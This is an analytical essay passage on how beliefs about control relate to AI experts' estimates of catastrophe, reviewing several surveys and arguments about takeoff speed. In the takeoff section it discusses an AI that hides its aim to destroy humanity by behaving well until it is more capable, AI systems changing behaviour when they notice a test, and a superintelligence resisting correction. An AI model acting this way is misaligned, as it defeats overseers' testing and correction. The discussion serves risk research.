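Some risks from AI do affect people separately. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate statements about what AI would do within ten years, from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen). "Destroys many jobs" averaged +46, while "threatens my professional future" averaged −18. The objection of Harris and colleagues also applies to reading this gap as Weinstein's optimism, because AI could destroy many jobs without most people losing theirs, and 22.5% of the respondents had already retired.

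Optimism also extends to groups. Dricu and colleagues review evidence that sports fans overestimate their team's chances and voters overestimate their candidate's. In their own experiment, participants estimated how likely fictional characters were to experience good and bad events matched for frequency, controllability and other qualities. Participants still expected more good events than bad ones for a character who resembled their own group, and more bad events than good ones for a character they would regard as cold and incompetent. Some of this difference could be accurate, because warm and competent people may really have better luck in life. But if a similar bias affects AI experts, it might lead them to trust their own company or country with advanced AI and distrust others. It would matter less when they judge whether anyone can control AI.

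Even a real bias in how people compare their risk with others' would not show that they underestimate their own risk. Someone might think she has a 10% chance of getting a disease and that others have a 20% chance, when everyone's chance is actually 5%. She wrongly believes she is safer than others, but she still overestimates her own risk.

We should expect overestimates of this kind for rare events. Suppose the true probability is 1%, and people make honest errors when guessing it. A guess can be at most one percentage point too low, but it can be 20 or 50 points too high, so the average guess will tend to exceed 1%. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe is small, the average P(doom) could be too high for this reason alone, whatever people believe about control.

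### Fate, chance and accurate forecasts

Forecasts of world politics concern shared events, as P(doom) does, and researchers can check them. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored tournaments in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as coups and elections. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. Each year it named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". Luck cannot explain much of their success, because about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of Tetlock's book on the project.

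Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) write in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that superforecasters tended to have a secular outlook and to think that everything obeys the deterministic laws of science. They were also more cautious about attributing coincidences to fate. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) gives the example of how people met their partners. When researchers remind people how easily they might never have met their partners, most become more convinced that the relationship was meant to be, but superforecasters accept that they could easily have married someone else.

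Mellers and colleagues do not give the size of the difference. Miessler, in *How to Become a Superforecaster*, repeats a ranking from Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* in which the average American scored around the middle of a scale of belief in fate, undergraduates at a top university scored lower, and good forecasters scored lower still. This account is second-hand and gives no correlation. The groups must also have differed in education and reasoning ability, either of which could have made the forecasters both more accurate and less likely to believe in fate.

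Some people believe in both deterministic laws and chance, and the two beliefs are compatible. A lottery ball obeys the laws of physics, but nobody can calculate where it will end up, so a forecaster has to treat the result as chance. Someone who believes in fate also thinks that the result had a purpose, or that it would have happened whatever came before.

Locus-of-control research usually treats an internal locus as healthier, and it counts both fate and chance as external. The superforecasters do not fit this scheme. In one pair of statements from Rotter's questionnaire, a superforecaster would presumably choose the external view that accidents control much of our lives over the internal view that there is no such thing as luck. In another, they would presumably choose the internal view that making a decision works out better than trusting to fate over the external feeling that what is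 going to happen will happen. The two answers cancel out in the total score, although both come from the same outlook.

Superforecasters may also answer questions about control differently for themselves than for the world. According to Mellers and colleagues, the most successful forecasters saw forecasting as a skill people acquire through long practice, which is an internal belief. They could believe this about their own performance and still think that a coup depends on luck.

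Belief in fate could raise or lower a person's P(doom). One researcher might think that AI will destroy humanity whatever anyone does, and another that humanity always copes. A third, who thinks the outcome may depend on which company happens to build a very capable system first, is more like the superforecasters than either of them. So even if belief in fate makes forecasts worse, that isn't an argument for a high or a low P(doom). The tournament questions also stayed open for months rather than decades, and nobody tested whether changing the forecasters' belief in fate would change their accuracy.

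### What the public thinks of AI

Studies of the public have tested more directly whether general control beliefs are related to views of AI. Brauner and colleagues gave German respondents a short questionnaire on general self-efficacy, the belief that one can cope with whatever tasks and difficulties come up. Each respondent then rated 15 statements, chosen at random from 71, about what AI might do. General self-efficacy had no significant correlation with how much people expected of AI, how risky or beneficial they thought it was, or how positively they felt about it. In this survey, correlations below 0.1 could reach significance, so any real relationship was probably weak.

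Respondents with higher AI readiness, a measure of their understanding of AI and confidence in using it, considered AI less risky (r = −0.175) and more beneficial (r = 0.274). Older people considered it riskier (r = 0.197). But age, gender, AI readiness and general readiness to use technology together accounted for only about 6% of the variation in perceived risk.

The correlation with AI readiness may arise because confidence in using AI makes it seem safer, or because people who consider AI safe use it more and become confident. Using a chatbot well is also different from controlling how AI develops. In a British survey by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, which Brauner and colleagues describe, participants felt powerless over the development of AI and thought that governments and companies were driving it.

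Brauner's respondents did care about whether humans control AI. Asked to pick the most important aim of AI governance, 45% chose human control and supervision, while 13% chose transparency, the next most popular answer. They also leaned towards expecting that humans will no longer be able to control AI within ten years (+18), and they rated this as riskier (+57) than all but seven of the other statements. They leaned against expecting AI to destroy humanity (−20) and gave that a lower risk rating (+42). Many respondents probably took "risk" to include how probable something is, since it makes little sense to regard losing control of AI as worse than extinction. The ratings therefore can't be converted into a P(doom).

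A newer experiment found no link between beliefs about free will and behaviour towards AI. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, had people play a game with two boxes. Box A always contained one dollar, and Box B contained either three dollars or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. Some of them read that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B contained three dollars only if the AI had predicted that they would leave Box A behind. (In fact, the researchers used no real predictions.)

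Because the prediction was already fixed, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only Box B. But people who treat their choice as a sign of what the AI predicted may prefer to take only Box B. If the AI is right with probability p, they expect 3p dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from both boxes, so they expect more from Box B alone if p is above two thirds.

In the second of four studies, participants who took only Box B gave up a guaranteed dollar. When a random generator determined the box's contents, 15% did so. When the researchers said that an AI had predicted the choice, the share roughly tripled, to 45% among participants who had not chatted with the AI beforehand and 42% among those who had.

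In exploratory analyses, Naito and Shirado found no association between people's choices and their beliefs about free will or determinism, even though someone who believes that prior causes determine all our choices might be expected to find such a predictor more credible. Choices were not associated with attitudes to AI either. The people who took only Box B tended to know more about AI and to be more willing to take risks.

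This null result is weaker than the size of the project suggests. The four studies had 1,305 participants, but only the second used the questionnaire on determinism, and the analysis covers the 301 people in its AI conditions. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.1 could easily go undetected. The analysis also looked at which box people chose in a game, which is not a forecast about AI. Still, the experiment shows that a small change in the situation can have a large effect on people's choices, even when their general beliefs seem to make little difference.

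### How far general traits predict particular judgments

Weak results of this kind are normal. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel pointed out that correlations between personality questionnaires and what people do in a particular situation seldom exceed about 0.3. Traits obviously related to the task do not always correlate more strongly. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, reports on 743 participants in the geopolitical tournament. Intelligence and political knowledge each correlated with accuracy at 0.22, and open-minded thinking at 0.10. The first two therefore each accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy, and open-minded thinking for 1%.

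Part of the reason is that the forecasters were much alike. On a short test of reasoning, they scored about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When people in a group differ little on a trait, that trait cannot explain much of how they differ in other ways. Similarly, if most AI experts have an internal locus of control, as one might expect of people with successful careers, locus of control would correlate more weakly with P(doom) among experts than in the whole population.

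Questions predict an outcome better when they are as specific as the outcome. In 1979 Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard reported a study of whether women used birth control pills over a two-year period. The women's attitude to birth control in general correlated only 0.08 with their use of the pill. The correlation was 0.32 for their attitude to the pill, 0.53 for their attitude to using it themselves, and 0.57 for their attitude to using it in the next two years.

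The German results for general self-efficacy and AI readiness fit this pattern. If AI experts were surveyed, their P(doom) would therefore probably have little to do with their locus of control, and much more to do with their answers to a question like "Could developers stop an AI system that acted against their wishes?"

More specific questions, however, can overlap with what they are meant to predict. A woman's attitude to using the pill in the next two years is close to a plan to use it. Similarly, anyone who answers that developers could not stop such a system has already given one of the main reasons for expecting a catastrophe. A strong correlation between that answer and P(doom) would be unsurprising, and it might mean only that the two questions measured much the same thing.

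## What surveys of AI researchers show

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI researchers to rate the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Those who agreed also tended to think that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks of AI, and to want very advanced AI sooner. This seems to be the closest any published survey has come to measuring experts' beliefs about control alongside their views on AI risk.

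### The off switch

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, had presented AI experts with standard arguments about existential risk and heard their objections.

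Some of the statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The table gives the average ratings for six of the nine statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
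| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

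Academics and safety researchers both leaned towards expecting advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, differing by only 0.36 points. They disagreed much more, by 1.64 points, about whether people could switch the system off anyway.

This comparison rests on very few safety researchers. Probably only seven of them rated the statements, because all nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh (1.29 is 9/7, rounded). If so, none of the seven agreed that people can always turn AI off, since seven ratings that average 1.29 add up to nine and cannot include a 4 or a 5. But most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where Field did this research, and they may have learned their views from the same people.

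Field also asked when people should build AGI. The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who answered never rated it 1.8. That gap is about as wide as the one between academics and safety researchers.

To see which beliefs went together, Field correlated the answers and linked pairs of statements with an r of at least 0.25. One set of linked statements, which Field called the view of AI as a controllable tool, contains the statements that AIs will be tools without goals, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other set, which Field called the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent, contains the statements that self-preservation drives will emerge and that researchers should be concerned about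 catastrophe.

### Does knowing the arguments change the belief?

Field's respondents also rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Only 21% said they knew it at least fairly well. The better people knew it, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23). With so few respondents, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.4 and just below zero.

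Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the survey respondents who knew the idea at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. That is plausible, since instrumental convergence is an argument that off switches might fail, and people who don't know the argument have one less reason to doubt off switches. But, as in the 2023 survey, people may have been concerned before they learned about the research, and safety researchers learn the field's terms and its conclusions in the same job.

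An experiment in the survey could in principle have separated these explanations. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, then asked them to rate the statements again. Three were warnings: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, the engineer Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on a dramatic near future. The fourth was a Wired article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase was not statistically significant, and respondents reacted to Aschenbrenner's scenario much as they did to the Wired article.

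The experiment is too small to support Field's interpretation of this result, which is that the two views are robust and people resist changing them. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so even a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The readings also took less than five minutes, whereas Soares's much longer talk at Harvard raised many newcomers' risk estimates.

### Two sets of statements, or two kinds of people?

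Field concludes that AI experts fall into two camps, but correlations between statements cannot establish this. Height and weight, for example, are correlated without people falling into two distinct body types.

At Field's threshold of 0.25, many people would hold mixed views. Assuming bell-shaped scores, as before, only about 58% of those with above-median confidence in the off switch would also be above the median in thinking the risks overstated. The other 42% would combine that confidence with relatively high concern. They might resemble Tobias, who trusts engineers to make obedient systems but worries about who will own them. One of Field's respondents wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than evil AI.

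Identifying types of researchers requires grouping people by their answers, instead of grouping the statements they respond to. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard did this for 2,352 AI scientists, using a method called latent profile analysis. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* The largest group, 41% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Another 29% had no clear view either way, 21% were positive and 9.5% were sceptical. These results suggest that dividing AI scientists into worried and unworried would misclassify a large share of them. However, Bao and colleagues asked about risks and benefits, so a similar analysis of beliefs about control might still find two camps.

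Some of Field's correlations also follow almost automatically from how the statements are worded. Anyone who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated will probably not want researchers to be concerned about them. The off-switch statement has a milder form of the same problem. The nine statements also make 36 pairs, and about two would pass the usual significance test by chance even if all the answers were unrelated.

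The word "always" is also a problem, because an engineer who thinks that switching a system off would work 99 times out of 100 should disagree with the statement even though she thinks AI is very controllable. Field's average for safety researchers therefore does not show that they share Walter's view, since they may only think that rare failures matter.

Even so, the statement does measure a belief about how much control people have over AI systems. Field's survey didn't measure general beliefs about control, such as locus of control, or ask how fast respondents expected AI to improve. The question about when to build AGI measures what people want, and Walter, who expects a fast takeoff, might answer "never" for that reason.

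Some people who expect AI to go well do not rely on human control at all. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses the arguments of people who have spoken about AI risk. It lists four optimistic speakers who argued that human oversight and safeguards can manage the risks, and three who argued that people can keep control and so avoid catastrophe. But three speakers, possibly including some of the same people, thought AI's own indifference or curiosity would protect humanity, and two thought rival AI systems would keep one another in check. A speaker who relied only on these last two arguments could agree with every "uncontrollable agent" statement about AI's drives and still have a P(doom) as low as Odile's.

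### Temperament among alignment researchers

If general traits influence views on AI, a survey that measures both in the same people should show it. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran such a survey in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, most of them under 30. They completed questionnaires on the five main personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), moral values, and several other characteristics, including self-control, risk-taking and patience. They also rated statements about alignment research and AI policy.

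Berg and colleagues then tested whether people's psychological scores could predict their opinions. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions. It might first split them by whether their self-control score is above 3.5, then split the higher group by neuroticism and the lower group by openness, and continue until each final group mostly shares one opinion. A single tree tends to fit quirks of the people in the sample, so the program builds many trees, each from a different random sample of respondents and with a random choice of scores available at each step. The forest's prediction is the most common prediction among its trees.

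The forest predicted many of the researchers' positions better than chance. Berg and colleagues weighted rare answers more heavily than common ones, so the forest could not do well by always guessing the most popular answer. Temperament and opinions about alignment therefore seem to be somewhat related in this group.

The program also calculated each score's importance, which is how much the questions about that score helped to sort people, averaged over all the trees. Self-control was the most important score for the question of how promising people found research on "controlling the AI", and the moral value people placed on liberty was the most important for the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development".

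These results are easy to misread because importance doesn't show the direction of a relationship. Self-control would help the trees sort people just as much whether disciplined people saw more promise in research on control or less. It would also help if people with average self-control differed from those at both extremes. Importance is also relative, so one score has to rank first even when none of them predicts much. With a dozen or so scores and 125 people, a different one might rank first in a new sample.

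Self-control is also quite different from locus of control. On the Brief Self-Control Scale, which AE Studio used, people report whether they can resist temptation and break bad habits. A prisoner might be highly disciplined and still believe, correctly, that the guards decide most of what happens to him. Someone who cannot stick to a diet may be sure that her weight depends entirely on what she eats.

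Berg and colleagues used "controlling the AI" as a label for a group of research topics that included preventing deception, editing models and making their goals robust. Respondents rated how promising this research was. A researcher might rate it highly because she thinks AI is easy to control, or because she thinks it is so hard to control that nothing else matters as much. The link between these ratings and self-control is intriguing, as Berg and colleagues say, but the shared word "control" makes it look more meaningful than it is.

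The result for liberty is easier to understand. People who score high on this value resist government control and defend individual freedom, so they would be expected to oppose a pause, which governments would probably have to enforce. Importance alone cannot confirm that they did. The scale also measures how much people value freedom from government, not whether they believe governments could enforce a pause, which would be a belief about control. More than 60% of the respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

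About 18% of the respondents, or some 22 people, said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. They agreed more than other respondents with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist". Berg and colleagues take this to mean that good leaders believe hard work is likely to bring very good results. But the statements do not mention work, and someone who expects things to turn out well whatever people do would also agree with them. They are therefore closer to Polak's essence optimism than to his influence optimism. The difference between leaders and other respondents may also arise because optimists are more willing to start organisations and pessimists are quicker to leave them.

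Respondents generally doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, but they were more hopeful about making significant progress than they expected their colleagues to be.

AE Studio released the anonymised answers, its code and an online tool for exploring the data. Anyone could therefore calculate a simple correlation between self-control and each opinion, which would show the missing direction of the relationship (positive or negative). This would probably take an afternoon, but nobody seems to have published it.

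The sample limits what a reanalysis could add. AE Studio recruited nearly all the respondents through a post on LessWrong, a forum whose users have long discussed AI risk, and promised to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. Few people who think AI is easy to control would have seen the post.

A parallel AE Studio survey shows how much recruitment can affect results. It covered about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* objected that respondents in much larger samples had ranked the movement's priorities differently. Effective altruists in another survey were also less agreeable, extraverted and neurotic than those in AE Studio's. Cameron B, replying for AE Studio, pointed out that the two sets of data were collected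 six years apart.

### Is AGI inevitable?

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, came closer to measuring beliefs about control over AI development by asking researchers whether AGI is inevitable. Their survey ran in June and July 2024, and they analysed answers from 4,260 people who had recently published work on AI. Of these, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither.

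Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 29% of respondents wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and four in ten did not. Support was much higher among those who thought AGI inevitable, who also tended to see more benefits than risks. But 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable.

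The word "inevitable" is ambiguous, so we can't simply conclude that people who feel unable to stop AI decide to welcome it. Researchers who don't think AGI is inevitable may believe that governments could prevent it, or that nobody will ever manage to build it. A sizeable group seems to hold the second view, since 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of those who did.

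A belief that AGI is technically possible could explain all these results without any belief about control. People who expect AGI to arrive have more to hope for and more to fear from fast development. People who think AGI is a fantasy would worry about hype instead. The UCL team would have needed a separate question to measure beliefs about control, such as "Could governments prevent the development of AGI if they tried?"

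The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its findings. 51% of respondents thought AGI inevitable, but about two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. At least a sixth must therefore have held both views. They presumably think that developers have some control over what they build, even if nobody can prevent AGI.

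### Halting research until AI is controllable

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, included a policy question about control in a survey of 475 people, two thirds of them academics, for a report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the proposal as a halt to AGI research until people can fully control the systems, and adds that some opponents thought a halt would be unenforceable.

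The 70% therefore includes both people who do not want a halt and people who do not think one would work. Ines would vote no because she thinks engineers can solve the problems as they arise. Walter might also vote no, because he expects companies and governments to ignore any halt. Because their opposite views on whether AI is controllable would lead to the same vote, an analyst could easily find no correlation between beliefs about control and support for a halt.

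Opposition to a halt coexisted with support for other forms of control. In the same survey, 82% thought that if private companies develop AGI, it should be under public control. AAAI (2025) also asked which strategies would make AI safer, and 74% chose education, 72% technical research and 61% regulation. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. These percentages are consistent with about 160 people answering, who were presumably more interested in ethics and safety than the other respondents.

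The AAAI result and AE Studio's finding that more than 60% supported a pause can both be accurate, even though they seem to contradict each other. AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers, who are unusually worried about AI, and gave them the milder option of slowing down.

### Who answers, and what they have to assume

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was one of about 20,000 researchers whom Grace and her colleagues invited to take their 2023 survey. He declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause doom. To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher expects. He also doubts that most respondents analyze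 the risks carefully before giving a probability.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the survey but later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

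Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. This seems right, and an assumption in a question does not by itself make it biased. A sceptic can answer "If somebody builds such machines, what will happen?" with a conditional forecast, though a headline that leaves out the condition is misleading. Van Erven's objection is more relevant to control, since respondents may imagine quite different ways of losing it.

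The UCL team's open question about respondents' greatest worry avoids suggesting catastrophe to them, but it measures beliefs about control poorly. The few who named alignment and control, and the 1.9% who named a lack of human oversight, may not be the only ones who doubt that people can control AI.

Refusals like Dietterich's also affect who is in the sample. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she does not usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to make their voices heard. She also noted that Grace and her colleagues had not recruited from the main AI ethics conferences. Such effects could be large when response rates are low, and the UCL team analysed answers from only 4.3% of the people they had invited.

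This kind of selection can shift an average, and it can also make unrelated beliefs correlate among the respondents. Suppose someone invites 400 researchers to a survey. Half think AI is controllable and half think it is not, and exactly half of each group have a high P(doom), so the two beliefs are unrelated. Suppose also that 15% of the researchers with a familiar combination of views (controllable with a low P(doom), or uncontrollable with a high one) answer the survey, compared with 5% of the others.

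Suppose a researcher invites 400 people to take a survey and 40 reply, a response rate of 10%. Of the 20 respondents who think AI is uncontrollable, 15 have a high P(doom), compared with 5 of the 20 who think it is controllable. The correlation between the two beliefs is 0.5 among the respondents, although it is zero among the people invited. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened in Field's survey, which had the same response rate. If it did, the two sets of beliefs in that survey could partly reflect who chose to reply, since people who like to argue about AI may be more likely to respond.

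Selection can also hide a real correlation if all the respondents have similar views. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds. Of the 272 experts, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so their views on control may have been too similar to show a correlation.

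### What no survey has combined

The surveys with the clearest questions on control did not ask about takeoff speed, and the studies that came closest to covering takeoff speed did not measure beliefs about control. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI could automate AI research and so speed up its own improvement. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. This may be because company researchers know more about what the newest systems can do, or because people who expect explosive growth are keener to work at those companies. With 25 interviews and no questionnaire on control, the study cannot show whether beliefs about control contributed to the difference.

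Forecasts of fast progress are also easy to misreport. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members what share of the panel would later say that a "rapid" scenario best described progress by 2030. A summary in *Introducing LEAP* reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress, and the organisers corrected the wording after a reader objected. People can misjudge their colleagues' views. In 2024, most of AE Studio's respondents did not expect AGI within five years but thought that alignment researchers in general did. A survey that measured takeoff beliefs through predictions about colleagues could therefore pair a respondent's own view on control with their guess about other people's views on speed.

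Most of this evidence is also old for such a fast-moving field. The UCL team collected its answers before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In Field's survey, only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI. Researchers who thought AGI was remote may have answered the off-switch question with a chatbot in mind, and might answer differently about a system that can work on its own for a day.

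| Survey | Closest item to a control belief | Takeoff speed | Alignment difficulty | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Whether people can always turn AI off | Not measured | Indirectly, through statements on AI's drives and on catastrophic risk | When people should build AGI |
| Berg and colleagues | None; self-control, liberty and trait optimism are different traits | Not measured; asked only about AGI within five years | Whether alignment research is on track | Support for a pause; promise of different kinds of research |
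| O'Donovan and colleagues | Whether AGI is inevitable | Not measured | Only if respondents named it as their greatest worry | Whether to develop AI as quickly as possible |
| AAAI | Whether a halt is enforceable, mixed with whether it is desirable | Not measured | Not measured | A halt until AI is controllable; public control; safety strategies |
| 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues | Inability to control AI, but only as a cause of extinction in one question | Measured | Measured, compared with other problems in AI | Priority of safety research; preferred pace of progress |
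| *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* | None | Views on explosive growth, in interviews | Not measured | Views on governance, in interviews |

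## How views on control enter arguments about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty

Many experts think takeoff speed and control are connected, usually because they expect that people can correct AI's faults if it improves gradually but not if it improves suddenly. Both claims depend on how machines and people will behave.

### Gradual takeoff and small failures

In 2019 AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic that people would develop advanced AI safely: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. None of them seemed to expect a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Shah was optimistic mainly because he thought people would probably fix problems as they came up. He expected AI systems to have less severe failures before any that caused extinction, and researchers to learn from them. He gave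 AI about a 90% chance of being safe without any extra intervention.

Shah used "gradual" to mean that a system twice as capable as a human would come before one three times as capable, and then one four times as capable, not that progress would be slow in calendar time. He would worry if somebody deployed a system ten thousand times as capable as a human when people had only a few months' experience with one twice as capable.

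The argument needs at least five premises:

1. Each AI system is only somewhat more capable than the one before.
2. Dangerous faults show up in weaker systems first.
3. The early failures are small enough to survive.
4. People notice the failures and remove their causes.
5. The repairs still work on more capable systems.

History gives some support to the premise of small steps. Hanson pointed out that most innovation consists of many minor improvements, and that the speed of the best locomotive rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. Christiano similarly argues that anyone who can build an impressive thing today could probably have built a slightly less impressive one earlier (Alexander 2022, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sudden takeoff, replied that progress can be smooth on a graph and still take people by surprise.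 For example, if an AI's IQ tripled every year, the rise from 5 to 15 would lead only to a minor paper, but the rise from 66 to 200 would change society completely.

Yudkowsky also gave a reason to doubt that dangerous faults show up early. In his example, an AI with an IQ of 200 wants to destroy humanity but expects to need an IQ of 800 to build the necessary weapon. If its IQ doubles every six months, its best strategy is to behave well for a year. People would then see small failures from clumsy systems but none from the most dangerous one. Systems need some awareness of their situation to do this, and Christiano said in November 2026 that they already change their behaviour when they notice a test (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

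Early failures will plausibly be small because weaker systems can do less, but the damage also depends on what people let a system run. A mediocre AI in charge of a power grid could do more harm than a brilliant one that only answers chess questions.

Whether people remove the causes of failures is a question about institutions. Asya Bergal of AI Impacts noticed that much of the interviewees' optimism rested on claims like the claim that they will, which economists or sociologists might be better able to judge than AI researchers. Shah's argument requires researchers to learn from a failure and not just "hack around it", and he said that historical case studies of how people handled new technologies could change his mind. Gleave was himself uneasy because he thought the field was almost obsessed with flashy results and paid too little attention to reliability.

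A general belief about control could most easily affect the argument here. Rotter thought people rely on their general expectations when they have little direct experience, and nobody has watched an AI company deal with a fault in a system more capable than its engineers. Whether someone assumes that the company will fix the fault or release the system anyway might therefore depend on how much they trust people to sort out their problems. This is an inference from Rotter's theory, and the interviews did not test it.

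### Sudden takeoff and no second try

The opposite argument has four premises: a jump in ability is over before people can respond, tests on weaker systems do not reveal how the new system will behave, the new system has a serious fault, and it can prevent people from correcting it.

Yudkowsky's case for the jump relies on AI improving itself. He imagined minds that run a million times as fast as a human's, completing a year of thought in 31 seconds, and asked whether they would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips. Christiano answered that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so the acceleration would build up gradually. Both can be right, because a process can accelerate smoothly and still become too fast for a government to follow.

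Even if AI capabilities jump suddenly, the new system may behave much as weaker ones did. Nora Belrose, who thinks AI is easy to control, considers a sudden takeoff absurdly unlikely but would expect today's training methods to work fairly well even then. A sudden takeoff removes the chance to find faults one at a time, which is fatal only if the system already has faults. Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt. The James Webb Space Telescope, for example, unfolded correctly about a million miles from Earth, where no crew could repair it. But its builders had spent years testing it on Earth, and Yudkowsky worries that nobody can test a superintelligence in advance in the same way.

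Walter could therefore be wrong about control even if he is right about takeoff speed. To support his view on control, he would also need to show that tests on weaker systems are uninformative and that a faulty superintelligence could resist correction, and neither claim follows from takeoff speed.

### Many opportunities and nobody in charge

The optimistic argument leaves out a disadvantage of gradual takeoff. In the 2022 essay, Alexander wrote that a gradual takeoff would offer "lots of opportunities to affect things, but no real locus of control". He meant that no single person or body would be in charge, whereas Rotter's term "locus of control" refers to people's beliefs about what controls their own lives.

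Alexander reasons that a gradual transition gives governments and companies time to notice what is happening, test systems slightly below human level and prepare. But many governments and companies then have powerful AI at once, so the outcome depends on economic and political competition. In a sudden takeoff, nobody gets much warning, and researchers must work out their theory of alignment in advance, without trial and error. However, the team with the first advanced AI controls the whole process and can do everything right without lobbying anyone.

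The second half of this comparison assumes that the first team can control its AI. If Walter is right about alignment, the team supposedly in charge would be the AI's first victims, and a sudden takeoff would not have this advantage.

The lack of a central authority also matters less for some problems than for others. Car makers, insurers, road engineers and the police made driving much safer without anyone in charge of them all. They had decades, though, and each could make some improvement alone. A race between AI companies is harder to stop this way, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

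Even a gradual takeoff would be fast. In Alexander's account, Christiano defined it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently takes about 25 years to double. If a parliament spent those four years passing a law on AI, the world economy would double in size before the law took effect.

Tobias trusts engineers but thinks nobody can control the race between companies, so a gradual takeoff might worry him more than a sudden one. Ines finds a gradual takeoff reassuring because she assumes somebody will use the opportunities it offers.

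### How many times can alignment fail?

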